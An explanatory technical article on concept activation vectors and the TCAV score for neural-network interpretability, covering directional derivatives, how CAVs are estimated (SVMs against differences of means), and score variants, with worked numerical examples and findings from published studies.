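# Scoring concept importance with directional derivatives along concept activation vectors

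## From pixel gradients to concept directions

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction inside a neural network that stands for an idea a person can name, such as "striped". Researchers use CAVs to measure how much such an idea matters to a trained network. For example, they can test whether an image classifier would give a photograph a higher zebra score if its internal representation of the photograph moved a little towards stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs and a method for testing with them, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The paper went online in November 2017 and appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. They were reacting to older explanations that score pixels, and they used derivatives as those explanations do.

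### Activations, logits and gradients

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called the layer's activation for that image and written a. Some layers produce a grid with several numbers at each position, which the analyst flattens into one list. If the activation has m numbers, the layer maps each image to a point in m-dimensional space.

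The network computes one raw score per class, called the logit, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The explanations described here use the logit rather than the probability, which can rise for "zebra" merely because the scores for other classes have fallen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images to maximise a class score.

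Let f(x) be the logit for one class, zebra. We can split the network at some layer so that the first part computes a from x and the second part, h, computes the logit from a, giving f(x) = h(a). This lets us ask how the logit depends on a rather than on the pixels, without changing the network.

The gradient of f at x is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, that give the rate at which the logit changes with that value. Simonyan and colleagues displayed these slopes as an image called a saliency map. They started from a linear model, where the score is w · x + b and the size of each weight in w is a fair measure of the pixel's importance. Near any one image, a linear function approximates the highly nonlinear deep network, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. The map shows the largest absolute slope across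 the colour channels at each pixel. Bright pixels are the ones where a small change would move the logit most, in either direction.

### Where, but not what

A saliency map shows which places in one image mattered to a classifier's output. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that labels a bird as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the head, chiefly the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or both mattered. They also report that such maps highlight the head or upper body for almost any bird, so the location alone does little to explain why the classifier chose this species.

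Kim and colleagues tested how well people read saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in each picture, then used performance on pictures without captions to determine whether each network relied on the image or the word. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how important the image and the word were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This was one small study of two kinds of map, run by the inventors of a rival method, but a result this close to chance is hard to dispute.

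Pixel scores also cannot be meaningfully combined across images. Averaging the maps of a thousand zebra photographs would not show what matters for zebras in general, because the same pixel position may be a hoof in one photograph and sky in the next. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) make this point in *MorphoSHAP*, writing that pixels from different images have no direct correspondence. In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, Hinns and Martens (2024) describe a hypothetical classifier that tells horses from zebras by a copyright watermark. Each map may highlight the watermark correctly, but if the watermark can appear anywhere in the frame, averaging the maps spreads its score across many positions and hides the shortcut.

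Averaging the maps does make sense when the images line up, though ordinary photographs rarely do. Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, averaged maps over retina scans, where each pixel shows roughly the same part of the eye in every scan once the right eyes are flipped. A plain average of 1,714 such scans still shows the optic disc, the bright spot where blood vessels pass through the retina.

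A class-wide explanation therefore needs a quantity that means the same thing in every image. Prabhakaran and colleagues get one by describing regions with a fixed vocabulary of sizes and geometric shapes, such as "small circle". Kim and colleagues let the analyst supply the vocabulary instead.

### A concept as a set of examples

In Kim and colleagues' method, the analyst specifies "striped" with example pictures rather than a definition. The concept set contains pictures that show stripes, and the reference set contains other pictures chosen at random or for contrast. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of the network's output classes. The sets can be small, and one of their experiments used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

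The drawback is that the analyst must think of the concept first. Achtibat and colleagues object that because such methods need labelled examples of concepts somebody already suspects, they lose the exploratory value of a saliency map, which can highlight something no one thought to look for.

The analyst runs both sets of pictures through the network up to the chosen layer and records the activations. Suppose the layer produced only two numbers for each picture. Each picture could then be plotted as a dot, red for striped pictures and grey for reference pictures. The two sets are linearly separable if a straight line separates all the red dots from all the grey ones. If the grey dots form a ring around the red dots, no straight line can separate them, although a circle could.

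A real layer has thousands of numbers or more, so the line becomes a flat boundary (a hyperplane), the set of points a where w · a + b = 0 for some weights w and constant b. The CAV is the normal to this boundary, the vector perpendicular to it that points to the concept side. It is w scaled to length one, written v from here on. Any linear classifier gives such a boundary, though the boundary differs somewhat between classifiers.

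Real sets usually overlap, so separability is a matter of degree, measured by the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the boundary. The examples have to be new, because when a layer has far more activations than the analyst has pictures, some flat boundary will nearly always split those pictures perfectly, whatever they show. Kim and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on held-out pictures. Classifiers for simple concepts such as colours did well at every layer, while those for objects and people improved towards the later layers.

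### Why a direction might stand for an idea

A concept like "striped" does not obviously correspond to a single direction, but research on language gave some reason to think it could. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reported that word vectors have a linear structure, so that adding and subtracting them can solve analogies. In the famous example, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) repeats, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives the vector for "queen". The step from male to female is then roughly the same whichever word it starts from.

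In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that the images that most strongly activate a single unit (one number in the activation) resemble one another. They also found that the images that most strongly activate a random direction, which mixes many units, looked just as coherent as a group. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, contains the meaning.

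Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) disagreed in *Network Dissection*, finding that by one measure a trained network's units detect more concepts than random directions do. They compared single units against a large collection of labelled visual concepts and counted the concepts that at least one unit detected. The count fell by 80% after they randomly rotated one layer's 256-dimensional space, even though the rotated layer carries the same information for classification.

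The dispute matters less for CAVs than it might seem. If a flat boundary separates striped pictures from the rest, rotating the boundary along with the space keeps them separated. A linear classifier can therefore find a concept whether it is represented by one unit or spread over two hundred. Bau and colleagues' result is evidence against expecting a randomly chosen direction to match a nameable concept, but a CAV is fitted to named examples.

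The closest precursor to the CAV is the linear probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached small linear classifiers to the layers of trained networks, without altering the networks, to measure how well each layer could predict the image's class. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Class labels are a favourable case because training pushes the last layer to make the classes separable, but does not do the same for a concept such as stripes. A probe can still be fitted to other labels, and a CAV is the weight vector of such a probe. In their acknowledgements, Kim and colleagues credit Nicholas Carlini as one of their motivations, because he had trained linear classifiers on the logits for concepts outside the label set. They added the step of taking a derivative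 along the CAV.

### The derivative along a concept

Start at the activation a of one zebra photograph. Take a tiny step of length ε in the direction v, let the rest of the network compute the logit from the new point, and see how much the logit has changed. The change divided by the length of the step, as the step shrinks to zero, is the directional derivative:

[h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε, as ε → 0, which equals ∇h(a) · v.

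Here ∇h(a) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.1 towards the concept raises the logit by about 0.04. A negative derivative means the step lowers the logit. If the gradient and the CAV are at right angles, the derivative is zero, and to a first approximation the step has no effect on the logit.

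The slopes behind a saliency map are a special case of the directional derivative, in which the network is cut at the input and v points along the axis of a single pixel value. Kim and colleagues instead take the derivative along a concept activation vector. They call the result the conceptual sensitivity of a class to a concept, and it is one number for each image. Because v is the same for every image, the sensitivities from a thousand zebra images can be pooled in a way that pixel slopes cannot. The TCAV score is the fraction of these sensitivities that are positive.

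### Encoded versus used

The procedure yields the classifier's accuracy and the derivative along the classifier's normal. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) relates accuracy to whether the concept is encoded, meaning that it can be read from the activations, and the derivative to whether the concept is used, meaning that the output depends on it.

A layer can encode a concept perfectly even when the logit doesn't depend on it. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂. Let a₂ be 1 for striped pictures and 0 for all others, let a₁ vary with something unrelated, and let the logit be h(a) = 3a₁. The line a₂ = ½ separates the two sets perfectly, and the CAV is (0, 1). The gradient is (3, 0) everywhere, so the derivative along the CAV is zero.

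A trained network can encode a concept that its task does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task because it never varied. Yet a probe recovered the tense of new sentences from the models' activations with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, which was about as well as it did on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, since accuracy was only 60 to 63% for models that started from random vectors. The experiment does not quite show that the models' outputs ignore tense, but it does show that high probe accuracy is not enough to infer that a concept is important.

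Inferring that a concept is unused because it can't be extracted is sounder than inferring use from extractability. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls extractability a necessary but not sufficient condition for use, since the later layers cannot use information that the activation lacks. But a CAV comes from a linear classifier, which can fail to detect a concept that is encoded nonlinearly, like the disc inside the ring, and h may still use that concept.

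The derivative is also not enough on its own. A classifier that fails to separate the two sets still produces a CAV, and in a space of thousands of dimensions that CAV will almost never be exactly orthogonal to the gradient, so the sensitivity will be non-zero. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) therefore require both measurements in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, which audits networks that grade spoken English, where a speaker's first language or age should not affect the mark. They treat such an attribute as a possible bias only if a classifier can recover it from the activations and its CAV also aligns with the direction that raises the score. They found that how easily a concept could be recovered was a poor predictor of its influence on the mark.

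Even both together are not proof. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, audited a skin-cancer classifier for an artificial microscope-lens mark that had appeared in none of its training images. As they made the mark coincide increasingly often with melanoma in the audit images, a linear probe assigned it growing importance, and two CAV-based scores were high throughout. They count these as false alarms, because the network never had the chance to learn the mark as a shortcut. A non-zero derivative is not in itself an error, since a network can react to something it has never seen, but the probe's result rose when only the audit images had changed, not the network. A CAV is also fitted to whatever images the analyst supplies, so the derivative is informative about stripes only to the extent that the CAV points towards stripes rather than something that accompanies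 them.

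## How the concept vector is estimated

The same images and network can yield different CAVs, because many linear boundaries separate a concept set from a reference set about equally well, and their normals point in different directions. Kim and colleagues required only that the classifier be binary and linear. Some researchers have since replaced the classifier with the difference between the two sets' average activations. The choice of method matters because a different v can reverse the sign of the conceptual sensitivity.

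### Fitting a boundary

The two sets contain n pictures in total. Let aᵢ be the activation of picture i, and let its label tᵢ be +1 if the picture is in the concept set and −1 if it is in the reference set. A linear classifier gives each picture the score w · aᵢ + b, which should be positive for concept pictures and negative for reference pictures. Linear classifiers differ mainly in how they penalise scores that have the wrong sign or are close to zero.

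A linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses the w and b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w · aᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖².

The first term is zero for a picture on the correct side of the boundary with a score at least 1 away from zero. Otherwise it grows in proportion to the shortfall. The second term penalises long weight vectors, and the analyst sets its strength, λ. A shorter weight vector gives a wider margin between the boundary and the points where the score reaches 1.

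Logistic regression treats 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b))) as the probability that a picture shows the concept, and looks for the weights that make the correct labels most probable. This amounts to replacing the first term with

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−tᵢ(w · aᵢ + b))).

This term never reaches zero, so every picture has some influence on w. If a boundary separates the two sets perfectly, scaling up w and b always shrinks the term further, so the fit has no finite solution without a penalty such as λ‖w‖². Ridge regression uses the squared error (tᵢ − w · aᵢ − b)² with the same penalty. Lasso also uses the squared error but penalises the absolute sizes of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

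The SVM's solution is w = Σᵢ αᵢtᵢaᵢ. The coefficients αᵢ are never negative and add up to the same total in both sets, so w points from a weighted average of the reference activations to a weighted average of the concept activations. Only the support vectors, which are the pictures on the margin or on the wrong side of it, have non-zero coefficients. When a layer has far more activations than there are pictures, most of the pictures are support vectors. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a late layer of seven image networks, support vectors made up 52 to 88% of the concept pictures and 79 to nearly 100% of the reference pictures. Using an SVM is therefore not very different from subtracting the plain averages.

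### Subtracting the averages

Let m_c be the average activation of the concept set and m_r that of the reference set. The difference-of-means CAV is

w = m_c − m_r,

scaled to length one. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, call it the pattern-CAV, or PatternCAV in later papers. They derive it by turning the regression round. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, whereas they predict each activation from the label. The least-squares slope for activation number j is cov(aⱼ, t) / var(t), and with only two label values the list of slopes is proportional to m_c − m_r. The analyst has no λ to choose, and the calculation involves no random seed.

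FastCAV starts instead from m, the average over all the pictures in both sets, and takes w = m_c − m. With n_c concept pictures and n_r reference pictures, m = (n_c m_c + n_r m_r) / (n_c + n_r), and so

m_c − m = [n_r / (n_c + n_r)] (m_c − m_r).

The factor in square brackets is positive (½ when the sets are the same size), so scaling to length one removes it. FastCAV and the difference of means therefore give the same CAV, with the same sensitivity for every input and the same TCAV score. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues derived this relation in *Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), after the two methods had appeared under separate names. The FastCAV benchmarks cover SVMs, logistic regression, ridge regression and linear discriminant analysis, but not the difference of means.

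Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how much time the simple formula saves. They computed CAVs for 48 texture concepts in eight image networks, with 60 concept pictures and 60 random pictures per CAV. In the last layer before classification, FastCAV was on average 46.4 times as fast as an SVM, and at most 63.6 times as fast. For the largest vision transformer layer they tested, with 1,049,600 activations, the time per CAV fell from 252 seconds to 6. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 CAVs to test one concept, which at these speeds would take 35 hours with SVMs and about 50 minutes with averages.

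The two kinds of CAV classified new pictures in that layer about equally well, with average accuracies within two percentage points of each other in all eight networks, but their directions agreed less closely. The average cosine similarity between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across the networks, which corresponds to angles of roughly 27 to 47 degrees. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this similarity high, and it is, since two random directions in such a space would be almost perpendicular. But when the vectors are 47 degrees apart, a gradient can still easily have a positive dot product with one and a negative dot product with the other.

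FastCAV and the SVM mostly gave matching explanations in the FastCAV paper's comparisons. For the class "ladybug" in the GoogleNet classifier, both methods ranked polka dots and stripes above zigzags, especially in later layers. The paper also uses both methods in ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which finds candidate concepts by grouping image patches. There, the top concept for "police van" got a TCAV score of 0.88 with FastCAV and 0.78 with the SVM. These comparisons can't show which method is more accurate when the two differ, because nobody knows how much GoogleNet actually relies on a concept such as polka dots.

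### Why a good decoder can point away from the concept

A linear classifier is trained to find weights that recover the label, and these weights may not point in the direction the activations move when the concept changes. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a two-number example. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, co-authored this earlier paper, and the example went online six months before TCAV.

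Suppose a layer produces the two activations (s + d, d), where s is the strength of the concept, say stripes, and d is a distractor that varies independently of it, say brightness. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives s, so the weights (1, −1) decode the concept without error. The second activation contains no information about stripes, and its weight of −1 only cancels the brightness in the first. But if stripes increase by one unit while brightness stays the same, the activations change by (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues call (1, −1) the filter and (1, 0) the pattern. They take the analysis from neuroimaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues had examined when the weights of a linear model allow conclusions about brain processes in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014).

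If the rest of the network outputs d, the second activation, then the model ignores stripes and its gradient is (0, 1) everywhere. The decoder scaled to length one is about (0.71, −0.71), so the conceptual sensitivity, which is the derivative along that direction, is −0.71 for every input and the TCAV score is 0. An analyst would wrongly conclude that stripes consistently lower the output. The sensitivity along (1, 0) is 0, which is correct. The decoder gives the wrong sensitivity because a step of length one along it raises s by 1.41 but also lowers d by 0.71, and the model responds to the change in d.

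Other models on the same layer show how far the error can go:

| Model output | Gradient | Sensitivity along the decoder | Sensitivity along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | (0, 1) | −0.71 | 0 |
| −d | (0, −1) | 0.71 | 0 |
| s | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| s + 3d | (1, 2) | −0.71 | 1 |

The model that outputs −d also ignores stripes, but its TCAV score along the decoder is 1, the highest possible. In the last row, stripes raise the output, but the derivative along the decoder has the wrong sign.

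In the first row, the TCAV score along (1, 0) is also 0, because the score counts only positive sensitivities. A concept with no effect and a concept with a negative effect can therefore get the same score, as Schnoor and colleagues point out in *α-TCAV*. To tell them apart, the analyst has to look at the sensitivities themselves. In practice, the analyst estimates the averages from a limited number of pictures, so the second entry of the CAV is small rather than exactly zero, and its sign can vary from one reference set to the next.

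The angle between a classifier's direction and the pattern depends on the noise. Weights can cancel a distractor that affects several activations together, but not noise that affects each activation separately. If d has variance 1 and each activation also has independent noise of variance σ², the best decoder is proportional to (1 + σ², −1). It lies 45 degrees from the pattern when σ² = 0, 27 degrees when σ² = 1 and 6 degrees when σ² = 9. Pahde and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for a distractor at any angle. They also prove that, all else being equal, logistic regression and (with enough examples) SVMs favour weights along which the pictures within each set vary less, which moves their directions away from the pattern.

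The ridge penalty has the same effect as the noise, giving (1 + λ, −1) when λ is suitably scaled. A strong enough penalty returns the classifier to the difference of means, as Schnoor and colleagues show for ridge regression in general. An analyst who sets λ therefore also chooses a direction between the filter and the pattern, usually without intending to.

Fisher's linear discriminant, an older classifier, gives the general rule. Its weights are

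w = Σ⁻¹(m_c − m_r),

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the sets, which records how much the activations vary, and vary together, among pictures with the same label. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the directions with a lot of such variation. If the activations vary equally and independently, Σ⁻¹ only rescales the vector, and the discriminant coincides with the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues use this fact to justify FastCAV as a substitute for the SVM, while calling the assumption strong.

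They also found a case where FastCAV seems to have failed. After the tenth block of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the SVM for one concept separated new pictures with 95% accuracy and FastCAV with 55%. Gaps of more than 25 percentage points occurred for 2.8% of the CAVs they computed, and in most of those FastCAV was the better classifier. But poor accuracy does not by itself make the difference of means a poor direction for the derivative. In the two-number example, the pattern (1, 0) gives each picture the score s + d, which predicts stripes poorly if brightness varies a lot, but (1, 0) is still the right direction to move in. It makes sense to use a classifier to check whether a concept is encoded, and the difference of means to measure whether it is used.

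Another reason to pair gradients with a difference of averages is that the result does not depend on the activations' units. Suppose we multiply one activation by 1,000 and adjust the next layer so that the network's output stays the same. The corresponding entry of the gradient shrinks by a factor of 1,000, and the corresponding entry of m_c − m_r grows by the same factor, so their product does not change. The weight in an unpenalised logistic regression also shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so its product with the gradient becomes a million times smaller. This can change the sign of the sum of these products across activations, and therefore the TCAV score, even though the network's output is the same. Standardising the activations first removes this particular problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip this step when training CAVs.

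### Experiments with known concept directions

The two-number example shows only that the error is possible. To measure the error in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues built three image collections in which they controlled the concept. They stamped a date and time onto 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of 25,331 skin images, and they brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in a collection used to estimate bone age. The third collection consisted of cartoon birds from FunnyBirds, a program that assembles a bird from a chosen beak, wings, eyes, feet and tail. The team trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 networks on each collection.

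They could produce the same picture with and without the concept, so they subtracted one activation from the other to find the direction in which the concept shifted the activation. They took this as the true direction for that picture and averaged its cosine similarity with the CAV over all pictures. The difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM in all 13 of VGG16's convolutional layers, on all three collections. The SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, as the theory predicts. Standardising the activations brought the classifiers closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was still closer.

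This comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the true direction is also a difference between activations with and without the concept. If the concept and reference sets consisted of exactly the pairs used to measure the true direction, the difference of means would equal the average true direction by construction. Still, the change in activations when a concept is added is a reasonable definition of the concept's direction, and it is the one needed for a directional derivative.

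They first tested the effect on sensitivities with a two-dimensional model that ignores the concept, rotating the distractor through 180 degrees. The sensitivity stayed at zero along the difference of means, but along the SVM's direction it rose and fell with the distractor's angle, even though the model and the concept had not changed.

The FunnyBirds test applies the same idea to trained networks. Each of ten classes has one defining part, such as a red wing or a yellow beak of a certain shape. Every other part is random, so the networks, trained on 500 pictures per class, could only learn the classes from the defining parts. Pahde and colleagues computed the TCAV score of each class for its own defining part and averaged the scores' distances from 0.5, which made 0.5 the best possible result. The difference of means reached 0.5 for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while SVMs, logistic regression,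 ridge regression and lasso scored lower. For ResNet18, every method reached 0.5. Its sensitivity was positive across the whole picture rather than only at the defining part, which may have made the total less vulnerable to noise.

This is good evidence that classifier-based CAVs can miss a concept that a network must be using. It is weaker evidence that the difference of means gives correct scores, because measuring distance from 0.5 counts a score of 0 the same as a score of 1, even though the defining part should raise the class score. The test also left out parts that the networks ignore, so a method that gave extreme scores to everything would have passed. The pictures of sensitivity by location provide some of the missing evidence about the direction of the effect. For a wing concept in VGG16, the SVM's sensitivities were negative overall because of noise away from the wing, while those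 along the difference of means were positive and concentrated on the wing.

In a more practical test, which uses neither the yardstick nor the score, Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks with a penalty on the squared derivative along the CAV. This should make the output stop depending on the concept if the CAV points the right way. They then stamped a date and time onto every test picture of the skin collection. VGG16 classified 28% of these pictures correctly before the correction, 36% after correction with the SVM's direction and 69% after correction with the difference of means. Its accuracy on unstamped pictures fell only from 82% to 80%. The advantage of the difference of means was smaller on the brightened X-rays, at 75% against 70%, and ResNet18 reversed the order, with 67% for the difference of means and 74% for logistic regression. For real sticking plasters in the skin pictures,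 the choice of CAV made little difference to accuracy in any of the three networks.

### What researchers use now

Standard software still fits a classifier. The default in *Show cases Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset*, a tutorial for Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, is scikit-learn's SGDClassifier, which fits a linear SVM unless the user changes its settings. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that the original TCAV experiments used the same kind of SVM. Captum also accepts a user-supplied classifier, so an analyst can use the difference of means instead with a few lines of code.

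Some recent research estimates the concept vector from average activations. *α-TCAV* (2026) lists PatternCAV and FastCAV as typical choices. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference of means in a system that finds concepts automatically and locates them in images. It cuts out the regions that show a concept, such as a beak, and subtracts the average activation of regions that show other concepts from the average activation of these regions. Its stated reason is the possible sensitivity of SVMs to outliers and to the choice of examples, rather than the problem of distractors.

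The difference of means includes anything that differs on average between the two sets, and cutting out the region also helps with this. If the striped pictures in the two-number example are half a unit brighter on average, the difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5), which is partly a brightness direction. The decoder (1, −1) still recovers stripes alone.

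## From directional derivatives to the TCAV score

Once an analyst has a CAV, computing a score for a whole class takes only gradients and counting. With stripes and zebras as the example, the procedure of Kim and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer, fit the CAV v for stripes from a concept set and a reference set, and check on held-out pictures that the layer encodes stripes.
2. Collect a third set, X, of zebra pictures.
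3. Run each zebra picture x through the network, and use a backward pass to find the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activation.
4. Take the dot product of each gradient with v. This is the conceptual sensitivity, S(x).
5. Divide the number of pictures with a positive sensitivity by the number of pictures in X. This is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat with new reference sets, and test whether the scores differ from what chance would produce.

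In symbols, S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, where a(x) is the activation of picture x and h computes the zebra logit from it. The TCAV score is

TCAV = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|,

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. One backward pass per picture is enough for every concept at that layer, so once the gradients are stored, each additional CAV costs only one more dot product per picture.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the TCAV score as the fraction of training examples whose class score rises when the input moves infinitesimally towards the concept. Strictly speaking, only the activation moves, and there may be no input that would produce the new activation.

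Researchers also differ on which pictures belong in X. Kim and colleagues use pictures labelled as zebras, whereas *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses the pictures that the network assigns to the class, which would leave out a zebra that the network mistakes for a horse.

A TCAV score describes one logit on one set of inputs. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, applied TCAV to a network that tells left-fist from right-fist movements in recordings of brain activity. Eye-movement artefacts scored significantly below 0.5 for the left-fist class. They warn that this doesn't mean the artefacts favour the right fist, because artefacts add noise and may lower the scores of both classes. As a simple check that other analysts could copy, they also used each class's recordings as concept sets. For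 the left-fist class, left-fist recordings scored above 0.5 and right-fist recordings below it, as expected.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two activations and the logit h(a) = 2a₁ − a₂². The gradient is (2, −2a₂). If the CAV is v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 1.6a₂, which depends only on the second activation. Here are five inputs:

| a₂ | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
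| 0.2 | (2, −0.4) | 0.88 | yes |
| 0.5 | (2, −1) | 0.40 | yes |
| 0.7 | (2, −1.4) | 0.08 | yes |
| 1.0 | (2, −2) | −0.40 | no |
| 1.5 | (2, −3) | −1.20 | no |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6, but their mean is −0.048. If we moved all five activations a distance of 0.001 along the CAV, three logits would rise and two would fall, and their sum would fall by about 0.00024. The concept therefore raises the logit for most inputs but lowers it on average.

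### Why count signs?

*Best of both worlds* (2021) justifies using signs on the grounds that the analyst does not know in advance how large a directional derivative to expect. A sensitivity of 0.4 means that the logit rises at a rate of 0.4 per unit of distance in activation space, but a unit of distance may be a large change in one layer and a tiny one in another. Suppose we double every activation in a layer and adjust the next layer to keep the network's output the same. Every sensitivity halves, but the signs, and therefore the TCAV score, do not change. Counting signs also prevents one input with a large sensitivity from dominating the result, as the input with a₂ = 1.5 dominates the mean.

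The TCAV score counts an input with a sensitivity of 0.08 as much as one with 0.88. A small change in a sensitivity near zero can also change the score too much. If the third input had a₂ = 0.76 instead of 0.7, its sensitivity would be −0.016 and the score would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. Schnoor and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function.

A score near 0.5 is ambiguous. Schnoor and colleagues interpret it as a neutral influence, which is right if all the sensitivities are close to zero. But a concept also gets 0.5 if it strongly raises the logit for half of the zebras and strongly lowers it for the other half. The analyst has already computed the sensitivities, and can plot them in a histogram to distinguish the two cases.

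### Linear final layers

The sensitivities in the worked example differ because the logit contains a square. If the rest of the network is linear, so that h(a) = w · a + b, the gradient is w at every point and every input has the same sensitivity, w · v. The TCAV score is then 1 if w · v is positive and 0 if it is not. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem. The theorem applies to the average-pooling layer near the end of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three common families of image networks, because only a linear layer comes after that layer.

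A score of 1 at such a layer doesn't depend on the zebra pictures, even though it looks like a consistent result across them. Photographs of trucks would give the same score for the zebra logit.

Average pooling is linear, so in ResNet and Inception the same restriction applies to the output of the last block before pooling. Aslam and colleagues report results that reflect this restriction for a network that classifies people in photographs as blonde or non-blonde. They trained 30 SVM-based CAVs for "necktie" at the last block of an Inception network. For the non-blonde class, the TCAV scores had a mean of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507, which match sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen scores of 0. The mean is therefore the share of CAVs that gave a positive directional derivative, which has the same sign for every picture under a given CAV, and not the share of pictures for which neckties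 matter.

To save time, Aslam and colleagues propose using the theorem to compute the score once at the pooling layer, with one dot product and no zebra pictures, and taking it as an estimate for the layers just before. They measure two layers' agreement on a concept as 1 − |T₁ − T₂|, where T₁ and T₂ are the layers' TCAV scores. With difference-of-means CAVs, the average agreement with the pooling layer exceeded 0.75 in 45 of the 60 combinations of network, layer and image collection that they report. The method reduced running time by 13 to 32%.

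Some of this agreement is automatic. If the same pictures go into both CAVs, the difference of means must give the same sign at the last block of ResNet and Inception as at the pooling layer. Elsewhere the agreement was sometimes poor, falling to 0.24 for an earlier ResNet layer on ImageNet and to 0.20 for DenseNet's last block on faces. The shortcut is reasonable for a quick check of a concept's direction of influence near the output. To see whether the influence varies from one zebra to another, the analyst needs an earlier layer.

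### Scores that keep the magnitude

Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivities as well as their sign, and several researchers have done so. The simplest choice is the mean, which *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* calls the magnitude TCAV score. *CEBaB* (2022), which estimates how concepts affect language models, takes the raw derivative for each input and applies the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, because the effects it estimates are differences between probabilities.

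Captum's documentation instead defines a magnitude score as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of all the absolute values. In the worked example this is 1.36 / 2.96, or 0.46. This formula can only give values between 0 and 1, but Captum's image tutorial shows magnitudes such as 1.75 and −1.75. Users should therefore check which formula their version applies.

The TCAV score counts positive sensitivities without measuring their size, so once every sensitivity is positive, it can't rise any further, however strong the effect. The tutorial tests stripes on 50 zebra pictures in GoogleNet, using integrated gradients in place of the plain derivative. At one layer, the TCAV score was 1.00 with each of two random reference sets, but the magnitude was 2.20 with one and 1.08 with the other.

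A measure can also take account of how consistent the sensitivities are. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, studied a network that looks for breast cancer in patches of lymph-node tissue. Their concepts were measurements, such as the average area of the cell nuclei, which doctors would find odd to describe as present or absent. They therefore replaced the classifier with a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activations, and used its weights as the concept direction. (Distractors can pull these weights off course, as they do a classifier's.) Their score is

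Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities),

where R² is the share of the measurement's variation that the regression explains. They then divide by the largest absolute value among the concepts, so the strongest concept always gets 1 or −1.

On 300 patches, the texture measure contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Another texture measure, correlation, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so it pushed the output towards "no tumour". The two scores agree on the direction of each effect, but Br makes the second look four times as strong. Br was also close to zero for a shape measure that the regression could not predict reliably, whereas that measure was still significant in a test on the TCAV scores. The drawback of Br is that it divides by the standard deviation of the sensitivities. If the logit depends linearly on the activation, all the sensitivities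 are equal, so their standard deviation is zero and Br is undefined.

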